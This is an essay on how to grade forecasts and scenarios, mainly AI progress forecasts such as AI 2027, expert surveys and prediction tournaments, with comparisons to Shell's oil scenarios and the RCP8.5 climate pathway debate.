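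Lifland and Kokotajlo mention a survey whose respondents predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%, so the respondents were also too optimistic. But the respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas AI 2027 was nearly right about OpenAI's. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. A forecast that was too fast by a third may therefore have been better than most of the alternatives.

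### Measures that fail before the deadline

Graders can only judge a prediction about a benchmark score if the benchmark still works. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that AI models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, so at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%, were defective. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a flawless programmer would score at most 84%, just below the 85% that AI 2027 had predicted. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise their scores without making them better programmers. The SWE-bench result is therefore weaker evidence of slow progress than it first seemed, and a later score above 85% would be weak evidence of fast progress.

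METR's measure of task length has a different problem, because its tasks are too short for the newest models. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The AI 2027 comparison path reaches three working weeks, or about 120 hours, at the end of 2026, which is more than seven times that limit. If METR reports only that a model can handle "at least 16 hours", the forecast could be exactly right or far too fast.

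The team has also given two paths for the same measure. Its original model has AI completing three-week tasks by the end of 2026. Its newer model includes a path that the team drew by hand, also meant to match the speed of AI 2027, on which AI completes tasks of about a year by then. A reader asked which path was the prediction. The two differ by a factor of about 17, so if a better test found that AI could complete three-month tasks, progress would be well ahead of the first path and well behind the second. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the story's rapid takeoff would begin in 2027.

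## Surveys and tournaments that attach probabilities to AI outcomes

AI 2027 gives no ranges, so its graders could measure how far off its numbers were, but not whether the errors were larger than its writers should have expected. The website AI Digest did ask for ranges in its survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025, the one whose respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

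AI Digest recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were far from a cross-section of experts. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Ajeya Cotra, whose older forecast had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, came third.

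| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
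| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

About 77% of these ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected if the respondents were well calibrated. But the 906 ranges covered only seven outcomes, so this is weaker evidence of calibration than the number of ranges suggests. For example, 47 ranges missed when revenue grew almost fivefold in a year. Ranges were also optional, and fewer than 40% of the people who answered a question gave one.

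The ranges still help distinguish an ordinary error from a real surprise. The median SWE-bench forecast was seven points too high, but most people's ranges included the true score. If Kokotajlo's team had put a range of 70% to 90% around their own forecast of 85% for mid-2025, readers would know that the team had allowed for the actual score of 74.5%.

AI Digest also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three decisions by one company are too few to show poor judgement. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

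Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than other respondents did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of benchmark results therefore did little to show which group was more likely to be right about 2030.

Sometimes we can tell that a group is overconfident before anyone knows the outcome. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) described asking his readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. When asked what share of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest, readers gave ranges so narrow and scattered that at least half must miss the result, whatever it is, although each reader claimed to be 90% sure.

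### Scenarios that add up to 100%

A forecaster can make a whole scenario scorable by listing it with alternatives so that exactly one must come true, then dividing 100% among them. Suppose she gives rapid AI progress by 2030 a 20% chance, moderate progress 50% and slow progress 30%, while a sceptic gives them 5%, 50% and 45%. If progress turns out to be rapid, the result favours her by 0.20/0.05, or 4 to 1. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three scenarios, so hers is 0.8² + 0.5² + 0.3², or 0.98, and his is about 1.36. Both scores are worse than the 0.67 they would have got by giving each scenario a one-third chance.

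This calculation is impossible for a writer who published only the rapid story, because she left no record of how likely she thought the alternatives were. Adding "about 20%" to the story would help a little, but if the story proved wrong, that would count against her by at most 1.25 to 1. Dividing the other 80% among the alternatives removes that limit. If two forecasters both give rapid progress 20%, but one gives 70% to moderate and 10% to slow while the other does the reverse, slow progress would favour the second forecaster by 7 to 1.

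AI 2027's two endings can't both happen, but they leave out most possible futures. The team could have made them scorable by adding "neither" as a third outcome and giving each of the three a probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs expert surveys and forecasting tournaments, has collected such forecasts. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists and four other groups about AI's effects on the American economy, including which of three scenarios would most closely match the world in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

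The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the economists gave moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%, which leaves 39% for slow progress. One superforecaster, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave 3% to slow, 48% to moderate and 49% to rapid. Slow progress would favour the economists' forecast by 13 to 1, and rapid progress would favour the blogger's by 3.5 to 1. Moderate progress would be almost no evidence either way, because both gave it nearly the same probability.

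An average can also hide large disagreements. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Some of the economists may therefore have forecast well even if their average forecast is inaccurate.

### Who decides which scenario happened

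These scores will mean little unless people can agree in 2030 on which scenario came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, planned to settle this by a vote. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match to what had happened. *Introducing LEAP* originally presented the experts' average answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

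But titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The institute grades answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If the institute graded by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%.

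The institute corrected its wording and said it had asked about votes because it wanted a question it could score. One superforecaster admitted he had misread the question, and titotal doubts he was the only one, so it is unclear what the 23% measures. titotal suggested asking for each person's probability directly, then asking about the vote separately.

The scenarios also have vague boundaries. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that respondents had no option for AI that barely improves. A member of the LEAP team replied that "slow" would still be the best match for such a world, which makes the set exhaustive. But the team member also said that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, whereas Bouchard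 put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 below 0.1%.

If AI outperforms every programmer in 2030 but no robot can load a dishwasher, two panelists could agree on all the facts and still vote differently, because one thinks programming matters more and the other thinks a scenario should match on most of its details. The vote would give the institute a result to score, but it would partly measure what the panel considers important. A few measurable thresholds would make the boundaries clearer but leave out much of what the scenarios describe.

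LEAP's questions about dates are easier to score, and they show how to publish a fast case properly, by giving both a tail case and a median for the same event. In late 2025, the median forecaster in every group gave a 5% chance that by the end of 2027 there would be three companies with at most five employees, each worth at least $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2032.

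Readers still need to check whether a median year is conditional on the event happening. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median forecast for when this would happen, if it did, was 2050. Someone who held both views would give it a 40% chance of happening by 2050. The same experts' conditional forecast for 2065 was 75%, which makes the overall chance 60%, so that person's unconditional median would fall between 2050 and 2065.

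### Forecasts that have come due

The panel won't vote on the three scenarios until the end of 2030, but AI progress has already outpaced some of LEAP's shorter-term forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter noted that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, which makes the jump look smaller.

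The experts were also too cautious about METR's task lengths at 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that their median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of the year, compared with an actual level of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, so more than four-fifths of the growth they expected by the end of the year had occurred in under three weeks.

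The Forecasting Research Institute has a longer record from a 2022 tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later happened.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
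| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, reading comprehension | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models produced all four results, so together they could favour the experts by little more than the largest single ratio, 3.7 to 1, rather than the 65 to 1 or so that independent results would give. Over all 38 resolved questions, including ones on climate and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. The AI results are a good reason to distrust superforecasters' very low probabilities for AI progress, but not their judgement in general.

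The next large test is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

### Pairs of easier and harder tasks

*Hurtling through 2026*, an August 2026 post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, directly tests predictions that a forecaster had labelled unlikely. In January, its author chose five areas and named two tasks in each, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing the first task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the second. The post describes how these predictions stood on 13 August.

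| Area | Task given about 80% | Status | Task given about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
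| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure or a visual novel to match named favourites | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The author calls a prediction "falsified" once AI can do the task, which is a confusing word for an event the author thought 80% likely. If the probabilities are right, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by 31 December. The August results are consistent with that. The number of completed tasks could still rise by then but can't fall, because a task stays completed once AI has done it.

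With so few items, one disputed verdict can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a rival had given each of the five harder tasks a 5% chance, and that the tasks are independent. If AI completes none of them, the result favours the rival by 2.4 to 1, but if it completes exactly one, the result favours the author by 2 to 1. In August, the only task that AI might have completed was the mathematics paper. AI agents had found verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that AI could explain its work well enough to write the paper alone. The author thought AI had met the prediction "in spirit".

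The tasks overlap too. A system that can make a ten-minute festival film can almost certainly make a coherent four-minute one, and the author now thinks those two thresholds were too close. Ten items could still expose a large mistake. If the harder tasks each had a 20% chance and were independent, AI would complete four or more of them less than 1% of the time. The author's impression was that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, though tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

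Scenario writers could borrow the idea of pairing tasks by publishing an easier milestone beside each ambitious one. Missing a milestone that was given an 80% chance is much stronger evidence against a forecast than missing one given a 20% chance, so the easier milestones would give critics a much better chance of finding out whether the whole forecast is too fast.

### Questions that would change a long-range forecast

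A good short-term record doesn't show whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The institute uses conditional trees to find short-term questions whose answers would change a long-range forecast the most.

A forecaster might give superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance, and give a 30% chance that AI systems will run month-long research projects alone by the end of 2027. If they do, she will raise her superintelligence forecast to 50%, and if they don't, she will lower it to about 7%. On average, the answer will change her forecast by 18 percentage points. She is also 90% sure that AI revenue will double by the end of 2027, which would raise her forecast to 21%, while a failure to double would lower it to 11%. That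 answer will change her forecast by only 1.8 points on average, so the research question is ten times as informative. She can then choose the question she would most want answered next in each case, and these follow-up questions form the branches of the tree.

Looking for early evidence is especially useful when people's estimates are far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. They can't wait until 2100 to find out who was right, but they can look for an earlier result that would bring their estimates closer.

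METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot with the institute in which eight experts and ten superforecasters made predictions that depended on hypothetical test results. One question was how likely the pace of AI progress was to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. The question separates AI 2027's central claim from its date, because someone could answer 90% and still think AI won't match those researchers until 2040.

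A conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition comes true. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, prediction markets seldom offer conditional questions partly because they have to refund everyone's money if the condition isn't met. The post also distinguishes conditional questions from causal ones. Month-long research projects might be a sign that superintelligence is near without helping to bring it about. Seeing such projects would then justify changing a forecast, but a government ban on them might not delay superintelligence.

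Writing down the branches also lets readers check whether the forecaster updates as she promised, even if the long-range question never resolves. If the research milestone doesn't appear and she stays at 20%, they can see that she had said she would go down to 7%.

### Registered rivals and bets

Forecasters are easier to compare when a critic publishes a rival forecast, as Lunt (2025) did in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. He predicted that by Christmas 2027 AI would not outperform most programmers or AI researchers, language models would still reason in text rather than neuralese, Chinese spies would not have stolen a model, and the market for AI companions would have at least doubled. He thinks language models are good at recall and step-by-step logic, but that their design makes them bad at finding the new connections behind jokes, business ideas and discoveries, so he expects their progress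 to level off.

Lifland replied that he agreed with most of the list in his median case, because AI 2027 was roughly his 80th percentile for speed. If 2027 ends quietly, both men will have expected it. If Lunt were to give a claim a 95% chance and Lifland 70%, the claim coming true would favour Lunt by less than 1.4 to 1. They disagree more about whether people will broadly acknowledge that language models are levelling off, but that claim is one of the hardest on the list to resolve. Lunt gave no probabilities, so readers can only guess how much a wrong claim should count against him.

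Some of his claims could prove false early. He predicted that AI still wouldn't generate important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident", and the proofs found in the summer of 2026 look like evidence against that. But he didn't say what makes a breakthrough important or how to recognise an accident. The claims about neuralese and stolen models are clearer, though companies could keep either development secret.

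Both sides of a bet must settle such details beforehand. Besides its open offer to bet, AI Futures Project promised critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Critics can earn these rewards with a good argument, without waiting for 2027.

People bet only when they disagree about the probability. If forecaster A thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, and forecaster B thinks there is a 1% chance, both should be happy for A to pay B 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it arrives by then.

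But A has a practical reason to refuse, because if she wins, she may be dead or money may no longer matter. B can solve this by paying her $100 now. She then pays back an agreed larger sum at the end of 2027 unless superintelligence has arrived. Ignoring interest, both expect to gain from any repayment between about $101 and $125. They still need someone to decide whether superintelligence has arrived, so a bet on a benchmark score or a company's revenue is easier to arrange.

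Bets can't settle why something happened. Language models might stop improving for lack of computing power even if Lunt is wrong about their design. He could get closer to testing his explanation by betting that much larger models will improve at recall and logic but not at inventing things, if he and his opponent can agree on how to test invention.

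## Scenarios published without probabilities

Many professional scenario writers deliberately give no probabilities. They describe several futures to help people prepare for whichever one happens.

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made this approach famous in the 1970s. Pierre Wack, who had headed the department that developed it, explained it in *Scenarios* (1985) after he retired. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually fairly accurate, so people learn to trust them and are unprepared for a major change. Forecasters can miss such changes because they tend to assume that tomorrow's world will resemble today's. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

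Shell's first scenarios were not much help. In France, its planners made four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy. Managers already knew that both were uncertain, so they learned nothing they could act on. The planners then tried to separate what was uncertain from what was bound to happen. They studied the oil-producing countries one by one and found that none had both ample reserves and a good use for the money from pumping them quickly, so the producers would have a reason to limit supply.

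In 1972 the planners showed Shell's managers two families of scenarios, one in which the oil supply was disrupted in 1975 and another in which there was enough oil. One scenario in the second family, called "three-miracles", required explorers to find large reserves in every oil province, producers to pump as much as their customers wanted, and no war or accident that would require spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance of having the necessary reserves. If there had been three independent provinces, the chance that all of them had those reserves would have been 0.3³, or 2.7%. Managers who expected business to continue as before could see that they were relying on premises they didn't believe.

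Wack called the disruption family the most likely outcome, and by 1973 his team considered a disruption inevitable and only its date uncertain. The team thought that only the discovery of reserves on the scale of the Middle East's in a place that could readily use the income, or consuming countries seizing control of the producers, could delay it. This was a much bolder claim than "a disruption is plausible", and the team specified what would count against it. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, earlier than in the scenarios.

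Wack judged scenarios by whether they changed managers' assumptions about the world. By that standard the 1972 set largely failed, because no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. Harvard Business Review (2013) similarly explained that Shell's scenario planning had never really been about predicting the future. Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less farsighted but had far more impact because senior leaders were more involved, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

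Usefulness is also hard to verify. Wack was describing his own department's success twelve years after the event. According to strategy+business, Shell made some extremely costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s that its scenarios might have helped it avoid, and most companies struggle to base decisions on the stories they imagine. A persuasive scenario can also lead to bad decisions, such as cancelling refineries because of a shortage that never comes. Shell allowed for this by writing two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to estimate how much it would regret preparing too soon. A government preparing for superintelligence in 2027 could likewise write scenarios in which it arrives in 2032 or 2042.

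### The dispute over leaving probabilities out

Climate scientists argued in 2001 about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. The year before, the IPCC had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely any of them was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that governments need to know roughly how likely a danger is to decide how seriously to take it. He argued that if experts don't estimate the probability, people who know less will guess it. If a city's engineers treat a low, a medium and a high scenario for sea level as equally likely, they will give the high one a 33% chance, even if its authors thought it had a 3% chance.

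Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies. The next century will happen only once, and its population, technology and politics will affect one another. They worried that expert estimates would create a false appearance of agreement and hide how much is unknown.

Another good reason to hesitate over assigning probabilities is that future emissions depend partly on decisions by the people who read the scenarios. A government that asks how likely it is to cut emissions is asking for a forecast of its own behaviour. Experts can still give conditional probabilities, by estimating how much emissions would fall under a particular policy and leaving the government to decide whether to adopt it.

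Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, criticised the storylines themselves in 2008. Like Tversky and Kahneman, they argued that a detailed story makes one future easy to imagine and other routes to the same result easy to overlook. Readers of a few such stories may therefore become too confident about the range of possibilities. *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* cites Morgan and Keith on the way poorly calibrated emissions projections contribute to poor decisions about risk. It also acknowledges that experts do not agree on a probability distribution for future emissions.

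The case for leaving out probabilities is strongest for complete storylines, since any exact path through the century has a probability close to zero. It is weaker for ranges of outcomes, such as annual emissions in 2050 being higher than today's. Experts will disagree about that probability, but they can publish their separate estimates, and readers will learn more from seeing how the estimates differ than from having none.

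### RCP8.5 and its critics

RCP8.5, a pathway of very high greenhouse gas emissions published in 2011, shows how readers can misunderstand a scenario without a probability. The number is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre above the preindustrial level. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that researchers chose RCP8.5 to represent the top tenth of the scenarios then available. That didn't give it a 10% chance, because nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely. If 10 of 100 published scenarios exceed a certain level and modellers add 25 more that also exceed it, the share above that level rises from 10% to 28%, but the real chance of exceeding it doesn't change.

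Many people nevertheless came to treat RCP8.5 as the expected result if governments did nothing more about climate change. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper on coral reef research, calls it a "business-as-usual" scenario. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame this on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote such scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. They say many other scenarios without climate policy had lower emissions and were just as plausible.

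Critics could test the premises of the emissions pathway RCP8.5 more than 80 years before it ends. It required annual carbon dioxide emissions to triple and coal use to increase fivefold by 2100. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for such an increase. Clean energy was also becoming cheaper, and coal use had levelled off. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) told researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that it was becoming less plausible every year.

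If the world never had enough recoverable coal, RCP8.5 was implausible when it was published, even if nobody had noticed. The fall in energy prices shows only that it became implausible later. Hausfather, Peters and Forster think that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, but that a doubling was. We should grade the judgement behind a plausibility claim on the evidence available when people made it, but also use everything learned since when deciding whether to keep using the scenario.

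Some climate scientists resisted the criticism. Michael Mann objected to the 2020 commentary on the day it appeared, in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to stop using the term "business as usual" but thought this alone was "not very substantive". *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, by Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), defended the pathway as a useful tool for assessing risks over the next few decades. They found that total CO2 emissions up to then were within 1% of the pathway's total.

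That match is weak evidence for RCP8.5, because critics who applied the same method to the newer scenarios found that two with lower emissions fitted much better than RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5. Running totals also diverge slowly between rival pathways. Suppose emissions start at the same level on two pathways and grow by 2% a year on one and 1% on the other. After 15 years, annual emissions differ by about 16%, but the totals differ by only 8.5%. A better test would use a measure that differs sooner between the pathways, such as the growth rate of coal use.

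In April 2026, the researchers who design emissions scenarios for the next round of climate modelling left SSP5-8.5 out of the new set. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, call its emissions "implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends in emissions. The new High scenario is meant to be "as high as plausible", with emissions in 2100 about a third above today's. Its designers stress that it is not business as usual, since it assumes that governments abandon climate policies and clean energy gets cheaper more slowly. They also warn against treating the Medium scenario, which continues current policies, as the most likely.

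They still give no probabilities, because estimating them would take subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. But they do say that a "plausible" scenario must have a "non-negligible" likelihood, and they call a scenario implausible if its likelihood is too low to matter for the purposes of the exercise. They set no numerical threshold. They also say that they judged the scenarios as if climate change had no effect on society. The warming in the High scenario might do enough damage to society to reduce emissions, so the scenario could be plausible under that assumption but much less plausible overall.

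President Trump responded that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" But RCP8.5 was a high-end case, and an outcome it describes can still happen even if its premises turn out to be wrong. Hausfather and colleagues estimate about 3.3°C of warming by 2100 in the new High scenario, with a range of 2.5°C to 4.4°C because the climate may be more or less sensitive than expected. WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* says warming could still exceed 4°C. The plausibility of that much warming therefore depends on climate sensitivity as well as on whether RCP8.5's premises hold.

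### AI scenarios that disclaim prediction

Some writers of AI scenarios have borrowed methods from Shell and the IPCC. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes its *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* scenarios as "not predictive". CFG chose nine developments that would matter to policymakers, such as AI automating AI research, and treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 512 combinations. It discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types of future. CFG reports that the British government used the same method for its AI scenarios for 2030.

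The disclaimer doesn't prevent readers from checking what happens, because CFG defined its nine developments fairly precisely. The table gives five of them.

| Development | What would have to be true | Difficulty for a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold | Companies may hide the ability or not use it |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can obtain a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations | Developers may not say how much computing they used |
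| US–China rivalry | Both governments start big projects, such as investments above $10 billion, to win a decisive advantage through AI | Someone must judge what the projects are for |
| International agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on AI development | Few, because the text would probably be public |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards can prevent misuse that would, for example, kill over a million people | A quiet year doesn't prove that the safeguards would have worked |

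The first threshold was still some way off in late 2026, if the AI 2027 team was right that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7.

If CFG had kept all 512 combinations, one of them would have been certain to happen, and readers would have learned nothing about the future from the set. The set is informative because the team discarded some combinations. For example, the team considered it unrealistic for the US and China to begin an arms race before AI could automate AI research. If both governments launch arms-race projects while AI still speeds up that research by less than a factor of three, that will count against this judgement.

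But not every discarded combination is a prediction. CFG left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse because it thought they mattered less to policymakers, and it says they aren't unlikely. A grader would also have to resolve a contradiction, because CFG defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year in its list of developments but as at least a year when explaining what it discarded.

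*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published with Alap Shah in February 2026, is a single story with much more exact numbers. It is written as a memo from June 2028, after AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has collapsed. The preface, as reprinted by the OODA Loop website, calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and says it aims to prepare readers for possible "left tail risks", meaning unlikely but very bad outcomes. According to Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026), the main figures include an unemployment rate of 10.2% and a 38% fall in the S&P 500 from a peak in October 2026.

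Official statistics will show whether these things happen, but not whether AI caused them. The two numbers matter less than the mechanism, which Invezz describes as a spiral in which job losses from AI weaken the economy and lead to more job losses. Critics can look for its early stages before June 2028. If AI agents do a large share of office work but displaced workers soon find other jobs at similar pay, the spiral will have failed at its first step. If incomes fall but spending holds up, it will have failed at the second. An S&P 500 peak in a different month would contradict a detail but hardly affect the argument.

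Some critics responded immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had used real-time economic data to argue against the scenario. Such data can count against a claim that mass displacement has already begun, but they are weaker evidence against a crisis that depends on AI agents becoming much more capable over the next two years.

Share prices also fell that week. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip "may have been the first partly caused by" a self-published work of fiction. Both qualifiers matter, because worries about AI had already set off several selloffs over the previous year, and nobody can observe how the market would have moved without the essay. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's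 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion. That broadcast had also periodically reminded listeners that it was fiction.

Even if the essay caused some of the selling, investors needn't have mistaken it for a prediction. Suppose they raised the probability of a 38% crash from 1% to 4% after reading it. The expected value of their shares would fall by 3% of 38%, or about 1.1%. A small market drop is therefore compatible with investors thinking the scenario is very unlikely, and isn't evidence that the scenario is correct.

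### Exploring, predicting and recommending

A disclaimer that a scenario isn't a prediction is easier to assess when we know the scenario's purpose. An exploratory scenario describes what could happen under certain assumptions. Citrini Research and CFG both wrote scenarios of this kind. A predictive scenario describes what its writers expect, as in Shell's 1973 scenarios, which presented an oil shock as inevitable. AI 2027 is mostly predictive, since its writers aimed for accuracy. A prescriptive scenario describes how people could reach a result that its writers want.

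*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI 2027 team's 2026 sequel, recommends a course of action. If governments don't follow such a plan, the outcome doesn't show whether it would have worked. Critics can still test the plan's assumptions about the present and its claim that each step would lead to the next. For example, if a plan relies on inspectors being able to detect secret training runs, engineers could test that in a trial at a few data centres before any government signs an agreement.

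A plan can also become impossible to carry out. The climate scenarios with the lowest emissions are built backwards from a goal, such as limiting warming to 1.5°C. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that many of the low pathways in the previous set no longer match what has happened in the 2020s, and that temporarily exceeding 1.5°C now seems unavoidable. A plan to reach an agreement before anyone builds a superhuman AI researcher would likewise become impossible if a company built one first. Writers of prescriptive scenarios can help readers by giving the last date on which each step could still be taken.

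Because the three purposes can overlap, a writer can easily change how they defend a scenario after publishing it. They might promote it as a forecast, call it an exploration when events go differently, and finally say it was a warning. Stating the purpose at the start makes this harder, but writers who want people to act on an exploratory scenario still have to show that it deserves attention.

### What a plausibility claim rules out

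Saying only that a scenario could happen rules out almost nothing. If the scenario doesn't happen, a defender can always say that "plausible" meant a very low probability. The claim can still be false, for instance if the scenario contradicts itself or needs more coal than exists. But most published scenarios avoid such errors, so avoiding them is poor evidence that a scenario is worth planning for.

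Recommending action based on a scenario implies a stronger claim than publishing the scenario alone. Suppose a scenario's writer tells a company to spend $1 million on preparations that would prevent a $20 million loss and have no other benefit. If the company cares only about its average gain or loss, this is good advice only if the loss has more than a 5% chance of happening. Anyone who accepts the advice is therefore relying on a probability, even if the writer refused to give one. Actions that are worthwhile in every scenario don't require this assumption. Shell, for example, gave its national companies more freedom to make decisions, which helped it adjust to several kinds of disruption.

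Writers who can't agree on an exact probability could therefore publish a minimum, such as "at least 5% by June 2028". Readers could then compare this with a sceptic's 0.1%. If the scenario didn't happen, that would still be almost no evidence against the minimum. If the writers gave the same minimum for many independent scenarios, and it was correct, the chance that none of them happened would fall below 5% only once there were 59 scenarios, compared with 14 for a minimum of 20%.

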